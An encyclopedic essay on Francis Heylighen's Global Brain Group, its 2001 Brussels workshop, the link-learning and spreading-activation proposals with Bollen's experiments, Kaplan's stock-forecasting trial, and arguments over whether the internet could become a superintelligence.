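# Francis Heylighen, the Global Brain Group and the Global Brain 0 workshop

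## The Global Brain Group and the 2001 Brussels workshop

Francis Heylighen (born 1960) is a Belgian cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in complex systems such as machines, organisms and societies. His best-known idea is that the internet is joining people and computers into a single thinking system, a "global brain". In August 1996 he started the Global Brain Group, an email network for researchers who had published on that idea. The group held its first workshop, Global Brain 0 (GB0), in Brussels on 3-5 July 2001. The speakers included Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who was building an artificial intelligence system at his company Webmind, and Joël de Rosnay, a French biologist and futurologist.

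Heylighen came to the subject from physics. According to Principia Cybernetica's *F. Heylighen*, a biographical sketch from 2003, he took his doctorate in 1987, worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics and relativity, and then turned to the question of how complex organisation evolves. The same question motivated the Principia Cybernetica Project, which the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn founded in 1989 and Heylighen joined a year later. *Principia Cybernetica Information Server* (Heylighen, 1994), which announced the project's web server, gave the project's aim as the "collaborative development of an evolutionary-systemic world view" with the help of computers. Members tried to answer old philosophical questions with cybernetic theory and published their answers as linked web pages. Heylighen created the site in 1993, when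 only some 200 web servers existed. According to Principia Cybernetica's *PCP-news digest*, a collection of the project's newsletters, the site received about 400 hits a day in 1994 and about 28,000 by the end of 2000.

### The idea and its vocabulary

The group uses "global brain" to mean the intelligent network that the world's people form together with their computers, stored knowledge and communication links. Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which grew largely out of the group's email discussions, adds that no person, organisation or computer controls this network, and that its "thought" goes on across all the parts at once. The broader term "superorganism" refers to a whole society viewed as one living system, with its members as cells. In this analogy, the communication network is the nervous system, and industry is the metabolism, which takes in ores, water and oil and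 excretes waste.

Two further concepts explain why a global brain might be intelligent. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems that its members could not solve alone, as ants do. A metasystem transition is Turchin's term for the evolutionary step in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control, as when single cells joined into multicellular organisms. The group's working hypothesis was that humanity was going through another such transition. The Principia Cybernetica FAQ compares this with the singularity, science fiction author Vernor Vinge's name for a predicted rapid transition to intelligence and technology far beyond the human level.

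Heylighen noted that evolution mostly makes organisms compete, and that transitions to a cooperative whole are rare because some members can enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Heylighen (2012), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, therefore concluded that humanity is not yet a superorganism. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell had proposed a partial remedy. They argued that a free rider is usually in a minority of one, so the pressure to conform to shared rules tends to restrain free riders, and groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the others. This seems plausible for villages or firms, but it is less clear how it would work for a single worldwide society, which has no rival group to outcompete.

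The image of society as a body goes back at least to Aristotle. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer made it the basis of his *Principles of Sociology* from 1876, but he did not give society a brain, because he argued that consciousness sits in one small part of an animal but is spread through all the members of a society. In the 1930s the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia that every individual could consult and that would help to end human conflict. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit, added the mental side that Spencer had left out. He expected the worldwide web of thought and communication, which he called the noosphere, to grow into a kind of super-consciousness. Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, simplified this vision in his 1982 book *The Awakening Earth: The Global Brain*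 and coined the modern name. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress then tied it to the internet. He argued that a brain has some ten billion neurons, that the Earth would soon have almost ten billion people, and that systems of that size tend to jump to a new level of organisation. Heylighen called this a coarse analogy and pointed out that the accepted figure for neurons had meanwhile risen to a hundred billion.

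### How the group worked

By 1996, then, the idea had several authors who had reached it separately. Heylighen's group brought them onto one mailing list. Principia Cybernetica's *PCP-news digest 1996-98* gives nine members at the start:

- Peter Russell
- Gottfried Mayer-Kress
- Gregory Stock, a biologist who had written about the global superorganism under the name "Metaman"
- Lee Chen
- Johan Bollen, Heylighen's doctoral student, who was working with him on web links that strengthen with use
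- Ben Goertzel
- Joël de Rosnay
- Valentin Turchin
- Francis Heylighen

Only people who did active research on the subject and had published books or papers about it could join.

Accounts differ on who founded the group. The 2003 biographical sketch names Heylighen as the only founder. Goertzel also gives him sole credit, in the profile *Francis Heylighen* and in his introduction to an interview with Heylighen for H+ Magazine. Heylighen, however, credited them both. He named them as founders on a 1999 Principia Cybernetica page about associated organisations, and in his 2012 history he wrote that they had founded the group together after coming into contact that year. Perhaps Heylighen set up and ran the list while Goertzel helped to conceive it, which would make both versions fair.

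The publication rule kept the standard high but left the mailing list silent. In the spring of 1997 the members decided to admit selected outsiders because, as Heylighen explained in the Principia Cybernetica newsletter, the founders were too busy and too few to keep a discussion going. He also feared that the topic would attract "many mudheads and crackpots", so applicants had to write at least half a page about their interest in the global brain, according to Principia Cybernetica's *Subscription to the Global Brain mailing list* (1997). Heylighen forwarded each successful application to the list as an introduction. About a dozen people of varied backgrounds had joined by the end of that summer. The published researchers remained as an inner circle, which the Principia Cybernetica FAQ describes as a "behind the scenes" steering committee for the list. This circle was to become an authoritative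 voice on important decisions about the global brain.

Nothing suggests that anyone outside the group ever asked for such a voice. The list stayed "fairly quiet" even with the new subscribers, according to Goertzel, who found the exchanges about human freedom the most interesting. Activity picked up in late 2000 and led to a concrete plan.

### From a Silicon Valley conference to a Brussels workshop

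De Rosnay suggested a conference on the global brain in June 1997, when Heylighen, Turchin, Joslyn and Bollen visited him in Paris. Three and a half years later, the Principia Cybernetica newsletter reported that an organising committee was forming, with Goertzel as overall chair and Heylighen, Joslyn and Mayer-Kress as members. They were planning a meeting in San Francisco at the end of 2001. By February 2001 they had split the plan into a small preparatory workshop in Brussels that summer and a large conference in 2002, probably at San Jose State University. The organisers were inviting prominent people, including Bill Gates and Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Goertzel recalled in H+ Magazine that the workshop was partly his suggestion.

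The announcement, the Global Brain Group's *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), listed four goals: to bring together a small, selected group of researchers, to have them discuss the theme intensively and compare their approaches, to reach a consensus on a general definition of the global brain, and to start preparing the programme of the 2002 conference. The organisers capped attendance at 30 to allow real discussion. Registration was free, but a committee refereed the abstracts and decided who could attend without giving a talk. The university and the Flemish research fund paid for the workshop.

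The rules for contributions amounted to a rough definition of a global brain. A talk had to concern systems in which people and technology interact, which show mind-like properties such as learning or decision-making, whose mind-like properties are spread over many components, and which could matter on a global scale. These conditions are broad enough that a stock market with electronic trading arguably meets all four, as does an international airline booking system if "mind-like" is read loosely.

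The programme had twenty talks, and each day ended with a discussion.

| Day | Speakers | Closing discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 July | Francis Heylighen, Cliff Joslyn, Parker Rossman, Gottfried Mayer-Kress, Bill Hibbard, Bruce Edmonds, Susantha Goonatilake | What the global brain is and how it evolves |
| Wednesday 4 July | Joël de Rosnay, Francis Heylighen, Johan Bollen, Bryan Thompson, Ben Goertzel (one talk alone, one with Yuri Macklakov and Vladimir Red'ko), Craig Kaplan | Which technologies can support it |
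| Thursday 5 July | Stephan Bugaj, Ben Houston, George Pór, Anthony Judge, Vladimir Mokiy, Shann Turnbull | How to design a global brain, and what the group should do next |

Three more people took part from the United States over the internet. Luis Rocha of Los Alamos National Laboratory watched videos of the first two days on a private website, then gave his own talk by webcast and commented on what he had seen. Kirstie Bellman and Chris Landauer demonstrated a MUD, a text-based virtual world where several users can meet.

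Five of the nine original members were on the programme: Heylighen, Bollen, Goertzel, Mayer-Kress and de Rosnay. Turchin, Russell, Stock and Chen were not. Turchin's absence is striking because his theory of the metasystem transition was behind much of what the others said. Ivan Havel of Charles University in Prague sat on the workshop committee but gave no talk. The Global Brain Institute, the group's successor, keeps a page of abstracts online that includes a text by Havel about internet culture, with a note that he had written it for another conference.

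The speakers' abstracts differed widely. Joslyn asked what anyone could mean by "global brain", now that the financial hype around the internet had given way to doubt. He proposed to look for "distributed knowledge systems", communities of people or programs that interact with shared information over a network, and to ask whether these could give society a new level of control. Mayer-Kress compared gatherings of people on a common topic to groups of neurons firing in step, about forty times a second, which is thought to bind separate impressions into one perception. A meeting of ten thousand already strains face-to-face contact, but he thought electronic tools might push the limit towards ten billion. Rossman, a retired scholar of higher education, drew on Wells in proposing many online encyclopaedias, linked across the world, with peer-reviewed articles that pointed readers to conflicting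 views.

Goonatilake, a sociologist, described genes, human culture and computer programs as three lines of inherited information that were beginning to merge. Pór, who studied how communities learn, complained that global brain research focused on the individual as a neuron and neglected the social side. Judge came from the Union of International Associations, a Brussels body that catalogues international organisations. *Simulating a Global Brain* (Judge, McLaren and colleagues, 2001) presented the Union's database of over 30,000 organisations, 56,000 perceived world problems and 32,000 strategies, with some 800,000 hyperlinks between them. It suggested that one might read the problems as the "neuroses" of an emerging global brain.

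These contributions are hard to see as one research programme. Mayer-Kress was making a claim about timing in networks, Judge was mapping an enormous set of documents, and Rossman was mainly worried about universities. Their uses of the word "brain" were compatible, but they didn't help each other much. Goertzel recalled in H+ Magazine that the participants even disagreed about whether the global brain already existed in 2001 in roughly its final form or still had to emerge through some major change. That disagreement implies that they had no agreed definition, and Heylighen mentions none in his report on the workshop.

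### What came of the workshop

In that report, for the Principia Cybernetica newsletter, Heylighen called the meeting "quite succesful [sic]", apart from a heat wave and undelivered drinks. As examples of the range of topics, he listed emotional values for the global brain, stock price forecasts and direct links between brains and machines. He admitted that there was "quite some work to do" to focus the thinking and integrate the approaches, but the enthusiasm encouraged him. He wrote that a community was emerging, and the participants had a new mailing list and an experimental web forum to continue their discussions.

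Heylighen also announced that three volunteers had filmed the whole workshop and would release the recordings on the web and on CD-ROM. One of them, Margeret Heath, was preparing a transcript of all the discussions and a map of the main concepts. No transcript has surfaced, so nobody can reconstruct who argued what with whom in the closing sessions. The surviving records are the abstracts, many full papers and slides, later recollections, and a list of more than seventy discussion questions. The questions range from "What is the global brain?" to whether it could escape human control, and end with practical matters such as where to hold the next conference and who might pay for it.

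Those last questions apparently never got an answer. The Silicon Valley conference almost certainly did not take place. Neither Heylighen's 2012 history nor the three newsletters from September 2001 to February 2002 mention it, although the newsletters report smaller events in detail, including an October workshop in Barcelona on "The Intelligent Web" at which Heylighen, Joslyn and Bollen spoke. The group continued, and Pierre Lévy, a French philosopher of collective intelligence, joined it late in 2001.

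The journal issue had a similar fate. The organisers had planned to publish a selection of the papers in *Foundations of Science*. An early draft of Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* later described the article as part of a special issue of a different journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, that "grew out of" the workshop. The article came out in 2011 in a book on evolution, and the 2012 version no longer included the line about the special issue. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* did publish a special issue on the global brain in 2017, but this was a new project. Its introduction, *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017), defined the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all human and technological agents as they interact over the internet, which is close to what the workshop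 announcement had proposed sixteen years before.

By then the group had become the Global Brain Institute, which the online magazine PESA Agora dates to 2012, with Heylighen as director. The institute worked within the university's Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), which records that the Yuri Milner Foundation funded it. It also took over the mailing list. In 2015 CLEA organised a conference in Vienna on the global brain and the future information society. This was the larger public meeting, held thirteen years later than planned and on a different continent.

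The institute has since merged into the centre. In 2018, Heylighen still listed it on his home page among the bodies he directed, but on his current university page he gives his post as research director of the Center Leo Apostel and does not list the institute. He describes Principia Cybernetica as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death. His research now covers the origin of goal-directed behaviour, a theory of consciousness, and a formal language for self-organising systems that borrows from chemistry.

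He still holds the central claim. The same page describes humanity as going through a metasystem transition towards a global brain, and he discussed that prospect with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021). His colleagues at CLEA have returned to Teilhard's vocabulary. Clément Vidal, a CLEA researcher who also works with the Human Energy project, has argued for treating the noosphere as the brain of a global superorganism and has called for an open letter in a major scientific magazine to make the case.

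## How the web was supposed to learn and think

By the mid-1990s several writers had compared the internet to a brain. Heylighen complained in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* that none of them explained clearly how it would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts. He and Johan Bollen tried to explain this in two linked conference papers, published in 1996, and both spoke about their proposal at GB0.

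Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, likened hyperlinks to associations in memory. A page about dogs may link to a page about pets, much as the thought of a dog brings up the thought of a pet. But associations in a brain change with experience, while a web link stays as its author wrote it. No author can survey millions of pages, so the web had become a labyrinth. Heylighen and Bollen wanted the web to reorganise itself based on its readers' behaviour.

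### Three rules for changing links

Their method was link learning, which changes the strength of links according to how people use them. It borrows a principle that the neurophysiologist Donald Hebb proposed for the brain in 1949: the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active at about the same time. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, turned this into three rules, each of which adds a fixed reward to the strength of a link:

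- Frequency: when a user goes from page A to page B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- Symmetry: the reverse link, from B to A, gains 0.3, because people interested in B may also want A.
- Transitivity: when a user goes from A to B and then to C, a shortcut from A to C gains 0.5, even if no such link existed before.

The frequency rule can only strengthen links that users already see. Symmetry and transitivity supply new candidate links, which users follow or ignore. Bollen and Heylighen compared this process to variation and selection in evolution. Some candidates will be poor. For example, a user who goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" creates a shortcut from "cat" to "cheese". If nobody clicks on it, it stays weak while competing links get stronger. The rules therefore strengthen a shortcut less than a link that somebody has used, although Bollen and Heylighen described the exact values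 as largely arbitrary.

The rules need information only about pages up to two steps apart, but they can link pages that are much further apart. Once a shortcut from A to C exists, a user can take it and go on to D, which creates a shortcut from A to D. In this way, a path that many people follow may eventually shrink to a single link.

### Spreading activation, with a worked example

Better links were also meant to improve search. A search engine that matches keywords will miss a page on "animal illness" when someone types "pet disease", and may return a page on PET scans. Heylighen and Bollen proposed spreading activation, a search method in which a signal passes from chosen items to linked items in proportion to link strength. Each page adds up the signals that reach it and passes them on. The process repeats until it finds a good answer or the signal becomes too weak.

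The numbers in the following example are an illustration and don't come from the papers. Take four pages called Dogs, Pets, Vets and Illness. One user goes from Dogs to Pets and then to Vets, and the three rules change the links like this:

| Link | Strength before | Reward | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs to Pets | 4 | 1 (frequency) | 5 |
| Pets to Vets | 3 | 1 (frequency) | 4 |
| Illness to Vets | 4 | none | 4 |
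| Dogs to Vets | 0 | 0.5 (transitivity) | 0.5 |
| Pets to Dogs | 0 | 0.3 (symmetry) | 0.3 |
| Vets to Pets | 0 | 0.3 (symmetry) | 0.3 |

Someone now searches for dogs and illness, so those two pages each start with an activation of 1. To stop the signal from growing at every step, the program divides all link strengths by 10 and drops any signal below 0.02.

In the first round, Pets receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from Dogs. Vets receives 1 × 0.05 from Dogs and 1 × 0.4 from Illness, for a total of 0.45. In the second round, Pets passes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to Vets, raising Vets to 0.65. The signals along the two reverse links are too weak to count. The program therefore proposes Vets (0.65) ahead of Pets (0.5), even if the Vets page contains neither "dog" nor "illness". Before the user's visit, the same search would have given Vets 0.52 and Pets 0.4. One visit raises both scores but doesn't change their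 order, and many people would have to take the same path before the shortcut had much effect.

Heylighen and Bollen's example was a dog that keeps licking a mirror. Its owner doesn't know whether this is a disease or a habit, and there may be no document that mentions dogs, licking and mirrors together. Activation could spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and so reach a text about animals that like to touch glass.

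On the real web, software agents, small programs that travel from page to page on a user's behalf, would do the searching. An agent that met several promising links would split into copies, each with a share of the activation. A threshold would stop the copies from multiplying like a virus, and users would contribute more of their own computing resources for wider searches.

A simulation presented at GB0 suggests that such agents wouldn't become clever by themselves. Goertzel, Macklakov and Red'ko let simple web agents evolve, and gave them neural-network learning and several ways to communicate. According to the abstract on the Global Brain Institute's page, the agents didn't use these abilities. Where food was plentiful, they spent 80% of their time mating and 20% solving tasks for food.

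### Four stages, and two ideas of a smarter web

Link learning and spreading activation were parts of a longer sequence. Turchin had described the evolution of the brain as a series of metasystem transitions, and Heylighen applied the series to the web. In his GB0 talk he distinguished four stages:

| Stage | What the web does | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | Sends and processes signals along fixed links | The web as it was in 2001 |
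| Learning | Adapts its links to the way people use them | Link learning or collaborative filtering |
| Thinking | Combines concepts to solve a user's problem | Spreading activation, the semantic web, and agents that know their user's goals |
| Discovery | Forms concepts and rules that nobody has entered | Clustering and machine learning |

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person based on what people with similar tastes have chosen. Heylighen, in *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web*, treated it as closely related to link learning, since both turn users' choices into a table of link strengths. Link learning also uses the order in which people visit pages. He compared the result to the scent trails of ants, which guide later ants to food although no ant has a map. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* describes a later version that combined the two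 methods and took account of how much users liked each page, so that a click on a disappointing page would count for little.

The thinking stage needed more than associations, because activation that spreads in every direction soon reaches almost everything. Heylighen proposed using the semantic web, whose pages carry labels that programs can use to interpret the content. Links on such a web have types, such as "is a" or "has part", and everyone shares an ontology, an agreed list of the kinds of things and relations that exist. A program could then answer a request for all diseases that attack non-carnivorous pet mammals. Heylighen and Bollen also wanted to keep ordinary untyped links, to avoid limiting in advance what the web could hold.

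The discovery stage was the least developed. If most dogs recorded as licking mirrors had the same nervous disease, a web at this stage would infer that licking mirrors was a symptom. Heylighen and Bollen listed several techniques that might do this, from statistics to genetic algorithms, but admitted that nobody had integrated them.

Bryan Thompson, of the company Global Wisdom, had a different aim, and in his GB0 abstract he contrasted the semantic web, which he saw as a way for machines to exchange proofs in a strict logic, with a "cognitive web" that would help people think, communicate and work together. CognitiveWeb's *The Vision* (2002) describes a system that would make up for the limits of human attention and help people make joint decisions, think critically and resolve conflicts. In a mailing-list post, Thompson gave the example of climate change, where people could share their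 mental models of it and reason together about uncertainty, goals and plans. CognitiveWeb's *History* traces the project to research on human memory and names the Global Brain project among its inspirations.

The contrast was less sharp than Thompson's abstract suggests, because his design also used semantic labels. He combined them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. They disagreed mainly about who should do the reasoning. Heylighen wanted agents to bring back answers, while Thompson wanted people to reach better decisions with the machine's help.

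### Bollen's tests

Bollen and Heylighen had tried out their rules before publishing them. The experiment ran twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time, according to Principia Cybernetica Web. They built a network of the 150 most frequent English nouns, gave the links small random strengths, and invited people from newsgroups and mailing lists to browse it. A visitor saw one word and a list of the ten words it linked to most strongly, picked the best association, and moved on to that word. The list could change after every click. The first run used only frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry.

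The network became orderly quickly. At the start, the list for "mind" included "table", "party" and "wife". After 600 selections across the network, the list began with "thought", "idea" and "research", though "light" and "law" were still there by chance. After 4,200, it contained only plausible associations. The words also fell into nine groups, including one for time (day, week, century) and one for control (authority, power, influence). The authors chose the labels themselves, and some fit loosely. "Intimacy", for example, covered love and family but also church, music and figure.

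At least six of the 20 strongest links in the second run began as suggestions from symmetry or transitivity, which supports the idea that those rules find useful links. The stability of the final network is weaker evidence, because the network would have stabilized anyway. Rewards were fixed while link strengths kept growing, so each new click had less effect.

The authors estimated from server requests that about 600 people took part in each run. The fullest account, Bollen and Heylighen's *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, reports 4,600 requests in the first run and about ten selections per visit, which suggests fewer than 500 people.

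A more serious problem was that popular words attracted ever more traffic. In the first run almost every path ended in one cluster of closely linked words, and the network learned hardly anything about words outside it. The symmetry rule eased this by creating links that led back out of the cluster. The lists also favoured words that became popular early, because people tend to choose what they see first and only about one in four asked for more words. Despite this, two runs with different random starts gave similar results. Their clusters overlapped by 76%, and their link strengths had a correlation of 0.58. The researchers rightly didn't regard two runs as conclusive.

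One possible objection is that such a system would favour the most popular opinion. Bollen and Heylighen replied that specialists would visit specialised pages and strengthen the specialised links there. This is plausible for people looking for something in particular, but Bollen and Heylighen's own visitors had no goal and mostly drifted to the same place.

The experiments couldn't show whether the network matched what people had in mind, because nobody had measured that separately. Bollen therefore wrote a program that browsed according to a known table of associations, and used it to train 20 new networks with 3,000 selections each. The networks correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, and with the program's table at 0.82. He had built the table from the two earlier networks, which looks circular. The authors answered that any well-structured table would have worked, and for this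 narrow purpose they seem right. The simulation shows that the rules can recover a pattern of associations from clicks, but not that people find information faster on a web that has learned this way, which was the promised practical benefit.

The evidence for spreading activation was even weaker. Heylighen used the 150-word network to play a television game in which players guess a word from clues. Given "control" and "society", the network produced "government". He judged that it played about as well as a person, but he gave no scores.

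### Kaplan's eleven-day stock trial

Craig Kaplan, the head of a small Californian firm, iQ Company, brought the only financial test to GB0. In *Forecasting Stock Prices Using Collective Intelligence*, Kaplan (2001) asked whether a group could forecast share prices better than its members. He recruited 63 people through a local environmental charity, and they predicted the next day's closing prices for shares of their choice. His program combined their 785 predictions into 401 collective forecasts, giving more weight to people who had done well on the same share before. It then simulated buying a share when the forecast was above the current price and selling when it was below.

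Over eleven trading days in February 2001, the average simulated trade gained 0.11%. Kaplan reported that the system had beaten the NASDAQ, the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones by 12.40%, 5.68% and 2.25%. These margins come almost entirely from the fall of the market. The NASDAQ lost about 12.3%, so holding cash would have beaten it by nearly the same amount. Kaplan's comparison also matches the average result of a one-day trade with the loss from holding an index for the whole period.

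Kaplan's better evidence was that forecasts improved when more people contributed. Those based on one or two people gained 0.02%, those based on three gained 1.73%, and those based on four or more gained 3.23%. But 368 of the 401 "collective" forecasts came from one or two people, and 16 came from four or more. Several of those 16 may have covered the same few popular shares on the same days, so one lucky market move could explain much of the gain. Kaplan calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference just under 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. He still converted the 3.23% into an annual return of 73.4%.

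A trial this short can show that the software works and that volunteers will use it, but it can't separate skill from luck, especially in a single falling market. It also didn't answer Kaplan's own question, because he used the indices as a stand-in for individual investors and never compared the group's forecasts with those of its 63 members. He acknowledged that he needed a longer test with more people.

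### What became of the forecasts

In June 2000 Heylighen thought a self-organising web was possible within five years, but the web as a whole never became self-organising. Bollen and Heylighen had seen the technical obstacles early on. A web server could identify the page a visitor had just left, but the transitivity rule also needed the page before that, so the web's basic protocol would have had to change. Links were also embedded in the text of pages, where only the author could edit them. An online shop or video site faces neither problem, because it controls its own pages and records everything its visitors choose. Link learning therefore flourished on company websites, and the companies kept their methods secret.

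In his 2011 interview with H+ Magazine, Heylighen said that his first paper on the global brain had more or less foreseen recommendation systems, such as those of Amazon and YouTube, and the constant access that smartphones provide. He and Bollen did write in 1996 that wireless portable devices promised a connection wherever the user was. His claim about recommendation systems is fair as to the principle, since they expected the web to learn from everyone's choices, though they imagined changing links between pages more than personal lists of products.

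Heylighen admitted that he had not foreseen wikis, websites that any reader can edit, although they seemed obvious in hindsight. The 1996 paper had come close, describing a web that would detect gaps in its own knowledge and ask suitable experts to fill them. On Wikipedia, volunteers find the gaps themselves. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* later made room for this in his theory by distinguishing between a process in which the web learns from its users' activity and one in which the traces that people leave online prompt others to develop new knowledge.

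Heylighen had also expected more of the semantic web. Goertzel suggested in the interview that people had no reason to label their pages until many others had done so. Heylighen partly agreed, but also blamed the difficulty of settling on an ontology. Even a list of professions is hard to finalize, because new jobs keep appearing and old ones merge. He had come to prefer loose tags that users add themselves, with more weight given to tags that more people choose.

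Recommendation systems in 2026 still learn from the pooled choices of their users. A typical system represents each person and item as a list of numbers, adjusts the numbers in response to clicks, purchases and viewing time, and ranks the items that the person seems most likely to want. In AI-based search, a language model turns the question into one or more searches, a retrieval system finds relevant pages, partly by similarity of meaning, and the model writes an answer from them. Such a system can handle the question about the mirror-licking dog. It connects "dog" with "animal" because of patterns in its training text and, unlike the 1996 plan, doesn't need readers to strengthen links or authors to label pages.

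One of the more general arguments from 1996 has held up better than the link rules. Heylighen and Bollen thought that artificial intelligence had stalled because programmers couldn't enter enough common-sense knowledge as formal rules, and that millions of people writing on the web would remove this obstacle. They also favoured loose networks of associations over strict logic. Language models learn from what people have written and store what they learn in weighted connections, although these connections are inside the model, not between web pages.

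## Whether the internet would become a superintelligence

Several speakers at GB0 expected the web to become a superintelligence, an intelligence far above that of any single human. In H+ Magazine, Goertzel recalled two main disagreements among the participants. One was whether the global brain already existed in 2001 or would emerge only after a sharp transition. The other was whether it would arise by itself, from ordinary technical and social activity, or whether some group of people would have to engineer it.

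Heylighen told Goertzel that he was "nicely in the middle" on both questions. He thought that human culture was already a collective intelligence, but a slow one, and that the internet would still bring some surprises. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, he compared society to slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live alone or together. He left open whether humanity would merge into one "super-being" or individuals would gain new powers and become many "meta-beings".

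Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). This is true if the word covers any group that can do things an individual can't, but then a large company also qualifies. Most of the arguments at GB0 were about something stronger, a network with a mind of its own.

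### Heylighen's argument from coordination

Heylighen called his first talk "Why the Global Superorganism Must Evolve a Brain". His abstract, on the Global Brain Institute's page, argues as follows:

1. People and organisations specialise because this makes them more efficient. They then depend on others for everything they no longer produce themselves.
2. Specialisation and faster exchange reduce "friction", so goods, energy and information move with less time and effort.
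3. Low friction also causes problems. People get more messages and options than they can attend to, a disturbance in one place affects many others, and small fluctuations can snowball into catastrophes.
4. Society therefore needs the equivalent of a central nervous system, which would filter information, keep track of causes and effects, and help people agree on how to control runaway problems.

He thought that most of this system was already organising itself, but that the hardest problems also required agreements between governments, such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

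His diagnosis has held up well. He named financial collapse and infectious disease as runaway problems, and the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic spread through the kind of connections he described. The last step of his argument is much weaker, because a society can need coordination and fail to get it. The United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol four months before the workshop, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. It's also unclear why coordination would require a superintelligence, when a treaty or a good warning system might be enough.

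### De Rosnay's threshold

De Rosnay expected new properties to emerge once the internet had enough links. He borrowed a model from Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist who used it to study the origin of life. In the model, randomly chosen pairs of buttons are tied together with thread. At first this produces only small clusters. When there are half as many threads as buttons, a giant cluster suddenly starts to form, and it soon takes in most of the other buttons. De Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links, and suggested that the internet would go through a similar transition at perhaps 0.5 links per website.

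The standard theory of random networks gives the size of the giant cluster. Suppose there are L links per node, and let S be the share of nodes in the giant cluster. Each link has two ends, so a node has 2L links on average, and it stays outside the cluster only if none of them leads there. In a large network, this gives S = 1 − e^(−2LS), which has these solutions:

| Links per node | Share of nodes in the giant cluster |
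|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% (the threshold) |
| 0.6 | 31% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 50 | practically 100% |

De Rosnay estimated that in 2001 there were 50 links per site, including bookmarks and email addresses. That is a hundred times the threshold, or fifty times if he counted each link at both ends, so in his model the transition was long past and the cluster was almost complete. He asked what would happen with 500 links per site and answered "probably a new form of macrolife" that would gradually become conscious of itself, but the extra links would hardly change the cluster.

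The model also measures only whether a path exists between two nodes, not what happens along it. A telephone network in which everyone has 50 numbers in an address book would pass the same test. In Kauffman's version, a link meant that one molecule helped to produce another, so a large enough cluster could sustain itself. A link between web pages does nothing comparable. A mind probably needs well-connected parts, but connection alone isn't enough to produce one.

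Mayer-Kress's threshold concerned the number of parts. In *Time-Scales, Meaning, and Availability of Information in a Global Brain*, Gershenson, Mayer-Kress and colleagues repeated his figure of ten billion, but added that the true value could easily differ by a factor of ten and that faster communication might lower it further. It's hard to see what could disprove a claim with that much leeway. They compared the internet to an infant brain that can't yet tell useful information from noise. They expected it to mature by losing connections, which fits poorly with de Rosnay's hopes for more links. They also warned that harmful patterns can emerge, and compared spam and terrorist networks to migraines and epilepsy.

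In 2026, Heylighen tested what a group of connected people can do without a leader. *Collective Thinking* describes two sessions in which about thirty anonymous people edited the same online document for an hour. They first had to write a story, and found it difficult to keep track of the plot. A discussion paper was easier, because people could work on separate sections, but it still had gaps and repetitions. Heylighen concluded that groups aren't automatically smarter than their members, and that correcting and deleting text matters at least as much as adding it. The experiment didn't include a comparison with people working alone, so it can't show that the group was smarter than its members. It does suggest that how people combine their work matters more than the number of connections between them.

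### Edmonds's objection

Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University argued that the internet as a whole could never become a brain, however sophisticated its interactions were. A brain's purpose, he reasoned, is to help an animal adapt, and brains spread because the animals that had them did better than others. Brains could spread this way because evolution copies, varies and selects whole animals, so it can sacrifice the interests of the parts to those of the whole.

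Edmonds classed the internet as a community whose members evolve separately. Each member of such a community improves its own position, and the community may even do slightly worse as a result. There is no population of internets that reproduce and compete, so no evolutionary process favours changes that help the whole at the expense of its parts.

He thought that parts of the internet could become brains. They would have to be distinct units that reproduce reliably, and their users' need for information would probably drive their evolution. They would also have to become quite complex before the benefits of a brain outweighed its drawbacks. He thought that trying to design intelligence into the whole internet would probably produce a computer rather than a brain.

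This is a good reply to Heylighen, who explained why a global brain would be useful but not what process would build it. It is less convincing against the possibility that engineers would build one, because people can design a system for the benefit of the whole without waiting for evolution, as they did with the internet's protocols.

The simulation by Goertzel, Macklakov and Red'ko supports Edmonds's point about cost. Its web agents were able to learn and communicate but did neither. Even when food was scarce, they only added random search to their usual routine of mating and simple tasks. The researchers concluded that evolution finds the simplest possible solutions. Intelligence apparently brought no advantage in a world this simple. The real web poses harder problems, so the result doesn't rule out intelligent agents there, but it counts against the assumption that evolving agents will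 automatically become intelligent.

### Webmind and the augmented human

Goertzel agreed that connections weren't enough. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from around 1996, he wrote that an intelligent system needs "not only clever parts, but also clever organization". He argued that connecting intelligent programs at random would no more produce a mind than connecting pieces of brain tissue at random. But he expected a "global Web mind" within years. He thought people would at first interact with it from the outside, through their computers, and that most of them would later become part of it.

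He wanted to use the web because no single computer was powerful enough. The best machines of the time, he wrote, had far less power than a chicken's brain. A purpose-built supercomputer would also become outdated too quickly. If someone started connecting 100,000 of the best chips in 1996 and took three years, and chip speed doubled every eighteen months, the finished machine would be only as powerful as 25,000 new chips. The web wouldn't have this problem, because its users keep replacing their computers.

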